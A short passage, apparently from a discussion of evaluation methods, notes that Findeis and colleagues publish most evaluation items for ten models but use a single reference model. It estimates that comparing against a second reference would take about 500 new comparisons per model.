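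Findeis and colleagues already publish most of these items for their ten models, including the annotator's instructions. They can't give a range across opponent pools because they use a single reference model. Comparing each model with a second reference, using the released answers of one of the other nine, would take about 500 new comparisons per model.
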